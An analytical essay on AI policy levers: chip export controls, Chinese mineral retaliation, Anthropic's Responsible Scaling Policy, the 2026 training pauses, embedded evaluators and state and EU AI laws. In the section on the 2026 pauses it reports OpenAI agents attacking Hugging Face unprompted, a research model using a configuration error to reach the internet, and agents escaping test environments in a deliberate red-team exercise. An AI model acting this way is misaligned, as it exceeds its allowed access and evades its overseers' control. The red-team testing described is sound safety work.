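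Renting chips abroad took little new technology. Reuters reports that until November 2026, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence, and Chinese companies could then rent the computing power to train and run models. This exposed a weakness in the argument that compute is detectable and excludable, because seeing a large data centre from outside doesn't reveal who its customers are, and a chip in Malaysia can serve someone in Shanghai. To address this, the November rule requires exporters to find out who the data centre's customers are. Nvidia has built software that could show which country a chip is operating in, but the company opposes a bill in Congress that would make such checks compulsory.

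China had its own chokepoints. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chip makers and weapons manufacturers use. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* describes the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's wider chip curbs. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) links China's April 2025 controls on seven rare earth elements to Trump's tariffs, so not every mineral restriction was a reply to chip policy. China broadened those controls in October, less than two weeks after Washington had extended its blacklist to subsidiaries. In the truce that followed, both governments suspended their latest measures.

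That exchange is the clearest sign that retaliation weakened an American lever, since the blacklist extension was in force for only about six weeks. Beijing has kept open the threat of further retaliation. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of its minerals ban, but only until 27 January 2027. That month it also threatened countermeasures over the new rule on data centres.

### Did the controls work?

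Supporters of the controls can point to what Chinese companies say and try to buy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Requests for 3.4 million American chips suggest that Huawei was not meeting demand, even if sellers asked for more than they expected to get. The Chinese government has also sought relief through diplomacy. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that stopping further controls is "very important for China". Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that controls on chips and tools were among the most powerful instruments the United States had in its technological competition with China.

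On this view, most of the failures come from half-hearted use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists what remained open to China, including some advanced chips under licence, many tools, computing power from third parties, open-source technology and training for staff. The failures of such partial controls don't show that full controls would be ineffective. But allies, exporters and successive presidents will not back full controls, which makes the lever weaker in practice. Supporters have to count this resistance when they estimate how much the controls can achieve.

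Critics argue that the controls have created the competitor they were supposed to hold back. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that they have made limited progress in constraining Chinese AI and advanced chips and have clearly accelerated Beijing's drive for self-reliance. American firms also lose revenue, some of which would have paid for research. And the restricted chips may be reaching Chinese laboratories anyway. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The claim would need confirmation from the companies or from customs records.

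Both sides could be right about different years. CSIS itself says the controls disrupted China's access to leading chips and tools, which is compatible with a loss of computing power now and a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. The two sides may also have different outcomes in mind. If a company gives its best model priority, a chip shortage might have little effect on that model but greatly reduce how many experiments the company can run or how many customers it can serve.

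To know how much of the seven-month gap the controls caused, we would need to know how large it would have been without them. If it would have been two months, the controls added five. If it would have been seven, because American companies had more money and an earlier start, they added nothing. If it would have been nine, because Chinese engineers with plenty of chips would have been less inventive, the controls shortened it by two. Some of the growth in Huawei's output would also have happened without the controls, because Beijing was pursuing self-reliance in chips long before 2022.

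The reversals make poor natural experiments because most lasted for less time than a data centre takes to build, and buyers changed their orders when they expected a new rule. It would be more promising to compare Chinese laboratories that had different stocks of chips in October 2023. If the well-stocked ones pulled ahead over the next two years and lost their advantage as their chips aged, that would be good evidence that the shortage mattered. Even then, the laboratories that bought the most chips may have pulled ahead because they were the most ambitious or had better engineers.

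### Leverage that wears away with use

The chip controls show that a node can offer leverage but lose some of it through use. While Nvidia's chips were freely available, a Chinese company had little reason to accept a slower substitute or pay a smuggler. Each restriction made those alternatives more attractive. In the delay formula above, every doubling of the target's computing power shortens the delay by about three months, whether the added power comes from Huawei, a smuggler or a rented server in Malaysia.

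Washington slowed this erosion by adding levers. It first controlled chips and chip-making tools, then memory, foundries, subsidiaries, transit countries and data centres. According to American Action Forum, in 2026 the administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The policy is still called chip controls, but it now depends on companies in dozens of countries checking their customers. The leverage of compute therefore has to be judged against the effort of closing these other routes, which was small in October 2022 and has grown with every rule.

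Some export controls lose their effect much faster than others. Nvidia got around the original speed limit within weeks, and Chinese companies could rent computing power as soon as a foreign data centre had room. ASML's most advanced machines are much harder to replace, so ranking nodes by substitution time would put chipmaking tools first, although restricting them has less effect in the first year.

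China's mineral export controls have the same weakness. A long ban on gallium would give other countries a reason to build refineries, and American officials already urge their allies to find other suppliers. Suspending the ban for a short period preserves the threat while giving rivals less reason to invest. The United States could similarly have kept its chip controls in reserve for a crisis, but the threat alone would have encouraged stockpiling. With plenty of Nvidia chips, China might have been ahead by the time the crisis came.

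The best time to use such a lever depends on when the delay matters most. Suppose a control initially delays a rival by twelve months, and that the delay shrinks by three months each year. If the control is imposed two years before a dangerous technology arrives, the rival will still be six months behind when it does. With four years between them, the delay will be gone, and the rival will have a chip industry that it might otherwise have built later. Someone who, unlike Amodei, does not expect powerful AI until the 2040s could accept every measurement of the controls so far and still reasonably oppose them.

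## What happened when one laboratory or one jurisdiction acted first

Chip controls work by denying a rival something it needs. A company can instead restrict itself, or a state can restrict the companies within its reach, and hope that others follow. Anthropic tried this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the European Union, California and New York have tried it with laws. In most of these cases, others later did something similar. The first mover may have persuaded them, or everyone may have been reacting to the same events.

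### One policy and eleven more

Anthropic's policy was built on if-then commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled its hopes that the rules would push its own staff to build safeguards in time, that rivals would adopt similar policies, and that governments might eventually write them into law.

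Anthropic's rivals adopted policies similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the British research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have now followed Anthropic.

Some of them had other reasons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (then called ARC Evals), published a general case for such policies in the same month that Anthropic published the first version of its own. The British government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies before its AI summit that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks by February 2025. Most of the 11 published theirs only after that promise.

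If the Seoul promise would have happened anyway, Anthropic's example brought OpenAI's framework forward by 14 months at most. But the promise itself used the if-then idea, since the companies agreed to set thresholds for dangerous risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Anthropic may therefore have influenced the later companies through governments, in which case its example had a much larger effect.

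The effect inside Anthropic is easier to see. To meet its own rules, the company built classifiers, which are programs that detect and block requests and answers about dangerous biology and chemistry. It switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025 and says they were affordable. It also says that some other companies have since built similar classifiers.

### The pledge that did not last

The original policy also committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026 with Version 3.0 of the policy.

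Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. Second, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, the requirements at higher levels were "very hard to meet unilaterally". For example, protecting a model from the most capable state hackers would probably take help from national security agencies.

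The new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on, and a risk report every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred an open admission to a quiet breach later.

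Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might loosen the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments. The imitators made much the same reservation. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 revision that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind wrote that its own measures might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them.

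Reservations like these are reasonable for each company, but they don't add up to a pause. If two companies each promise to stop provided that the other stops, both can carry on without breaking their word. To prevent that, one of them has to stop first or both have to sign the same agreement. The part of Anthropic's policy that spread most easily was therefore the part that a company could adopt alone without much harm to itself. The most demanding part did not survive even at Anthropic, much as the theory that competition overrides any single company would predict.

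### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, companies began to pause anyway. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. On 12 September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. Later that month an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models.

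| When | Company | What it held back | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Frontier training | Resumed before the September pause |
| August | Anthropic | Some riskier training environments | Announced as a pause of several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
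| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Delayed until January at the earliest |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Paused |

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had AI agents try to break out of their closed test environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the faults. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. A short pause at one company can therefore also make other people's systems safer.

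Anthropic's delay was longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had also released two new frontier models earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

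OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's call, so the call cannot have caused it. OpenAI's September pause followed a new incident of its own. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, but he had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

Many people inside the companies were already worried. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Shared worry explains the pauses better than imitation does, since there is no clear case of one company stopping because another had.

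### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Imitation is more plausible for one part of Amodei's September plan, his commitment to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic. These outside experts would have access similar to an employee's, check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly said his company would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" but did not name any policy (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay.

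In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can black out narrowly defined details, and METR can object publicly.

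METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk. According to The Straits Times' summary of one finding, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Readers learned something the company might never have published, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

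OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI decides what each evaluator may see based on what that evaluator's project requires. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

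Altman's reply repeated Amodei's terms, which is the best evidence in this episode of one laboratory directly influencing another. Yet OpenAI may already have been moving in that direction. It presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also mentions a Californian lawsuit in the same week. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a model-testing body even before Amodei published his essay, because of a July essay by Hassabis.

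So some form of outside evaluation was probably coming. Anthropic contributed a demanding public standard for how much evaluators should see, and critics then used that standard to judge OpenAI.

The accord also included companies that had not matched the pledge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* dismissed it as a 308-word document with no deadlines or penalties, which asked for less than the laboratories had publicly demanded. By early December it had some dates, though there is still no penalty for missing them. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six companies, which include Meta and Nvidia, agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January.

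### What a lone delay does to the frontier

A company that slows down alone changes when the most advanced models appear only if it was ahead. Suppose that its rivals carry on exactly as before. The date on which somebody reaches a given capability then moves by

delay to the frontier = the smaller of (the leader's delay, the leader's lead over the next company)

If the leading company is three months ahead, a six-week pause delays the frontier by the full six weeks. If it is only two weeks ahead, the same pause delays the frontier by two weeks, and a rival leads for the remaining four. A pause by the second-place company does not delay the frontier. If the top two companies both pause for six weeks and the third is far behind, the frontier is delayed by six weeks, whatever the gap between the first two.

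Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the formula, the same closeness limits what the delay can achieve for anyone outside Anthropic. Rivals might also slow down a little if they felt less pressure or had fewer of Anthropic's ideas to learn from, or they might speed up to take its place.

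There are few signs that they relaxed. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* describes product launches by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the first half of October, when the chief executives had all just endorsed slower progress. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous blog post and so a weak source, claims that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Even if that is correct, Google would have trained those models before Anthropic announced its delay, so the releases are little evidence of how Google will respond.

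Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that American law impose speed limits of this kind, and The Straits Times reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's leaders responded to the essay within hours, but instead suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become.

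In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argued that Anthropic's two-week wait was absurdly short, comparing the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumed for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers could use the previous model while they waited. In Anthropic's defence, the company describes the shorter wait as an experiment, and lawmakers can more easily write a rule that one company has already tried.

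### How a law spreads

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the worldwide influence of European rules "the Brussels effect" and described two ways it happens. Companies may apply one jurisdiction's standard everywhere because that is simpler than running several versions of a product, or other legislatures may copy the law.

A company will apply one standard everywhere if

cost of running separate versions > extra cost of meeting the standard in all other markets

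If separate versions of a product would cost a company $8 million a year and meeting the standard in its other markets would cost $5 million, it saves $3 million by selling one version. It may also leave the market if compliance costs more than it earns there. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-processing models from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its main difficulty was with data protection rather than the AI Act, but the case shows that a strict law sometimes keeps companies away.

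Some duties therefore spread further than others beyond the jurisdiction that imposes them. Developers train a large model once, so a rule about training tends to affect every customer. Anyone can read a safety framework that a company publishes to satisfy one government. But a company can easily add a warning label or a human reviewer in one country only.

### Europe's law and its delays

The EU AI Act has had some influence through both routes. Under its code of practice, developers of the most powerful models write safety frameworks and assess serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, so the conduct of these American companies is partly subject to a European document. Meta refused to sign. However, all three signatories had frameworks before the code existed, and Anthropic claims that its own policy helped inform the code, so some of the influence ran from American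 companies to the EU.

Colorado passed a law in May 2024 with special duties for "high-risk" AI systems, and South Korea passed one that December for "high-impact" AI. Both laws divide AI by risk, as the European law does. This similarity is weaker evidence of European influence than shared wording would be, since lawmakers who worry about automated decisions on jobs and loans could arrive at such categories independently.

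In 2026, the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies now have less reason to build a worldwide compliance system around rules that may change again, and other legislatures will have to wait longer to see whether those rules work. Colorado had already postponed its law in 2025, so it did not copy the EU's final decision to delay. Both faced industry opposition and doubts about whether their rules were workable. Shared pressures can therefore lead jurisdictions to delay rules as well as adopt them.

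The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which are the most relevant to frontier laboratories, began in August 2025 despite the delays to other parts of the Act.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Besides the incident reports and quarterly summaries described earlier, it requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic and GovAI both say the laboratories' voluntary frameworks helped shape the law. This is plausible because the law requires the kind of document those companies were already writing. But California had its own reasons to act. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report.

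Several leading laboratories have their headquarters in California, so the state can affect AI far beyond its borders without persuading anyone else. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and says it was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The law makes a framework harder to abandon but does not stop a company from weakening it. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz saw this as proof that a company can write one document for the law and another "for real". A less suspicious explanation is that companies promise less when a court can fine them for breaking their promises. Either way, a regulator who makes a voluntary practice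 mandatory may get a more reliable commitment to a lower standard.

New York is the clearest case of copying. California's law didn't prompt the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along Californian lines. They kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, but dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Following California therefore weakened New York's law in an important respect, but also made it easier for companies to comply with both laws. The act takes effect in January 2027.

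The same comparison of texts would help to explain Illinois's SB 315, since the bill's timing doesn't show whether Illinois copied California or acted out of the same alarm. Definitions and thresholds that match California's word for word would be evidence of copying, but different rules for the same dangers could easily come from shared alarm.

A state that acts early may also provoke a national government to override state laws. Lotz reports that state laws have fuelled a debate in Washington over this step, known as federal preemption. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress instead set a maximum, the early state laws would have led to weaker rules in the strictest states, though perhaps stronger ones in states that had none.

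### Futile or decisive

People who think acting first is futile usually point to governments. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that any real slowdown depends on the American and Chinese presidents, and that both rejected Amodei's call. If so, agreement among the companies would matter little.

AI Central makes a different complaint, that leading companies call for safety rules because only they can afford to comply. If so, other large companies might follow the first mover out of self-interest, and the spread of a practice would not show that it made anyone safer. A particular rule could still be useful, since a costly test can protect the public while burdening small competitors.

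Amodei's case for acting first depends on competition for staff and customers. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could explain why a well-known laboratory has leverage over others without formal power. But the evidence is his own account of his company, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. A better test would be whether the companies that lose the most recruits to Anthropic adopt its practices soonest.

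Amodei also admits that a leading company can do more to move others towards better practices, but that its lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad tradeoff if the leading companies' safety practices are still inadequate. Supporters of acting first have to show that the practices Anthropic spreads reduce the danger more than its competition increases it.

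So far, others have copied frameworks, evaluators and disclosure laws much more readily than delays. Anthropic's next decision will be a better test than its announcements, because the company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January. If it does so while a close rival moves ahead, setting the example will cost it revenue. If that rival then delays a model too, without an incident or a government order of its own, the case for acting first will be much stronger.
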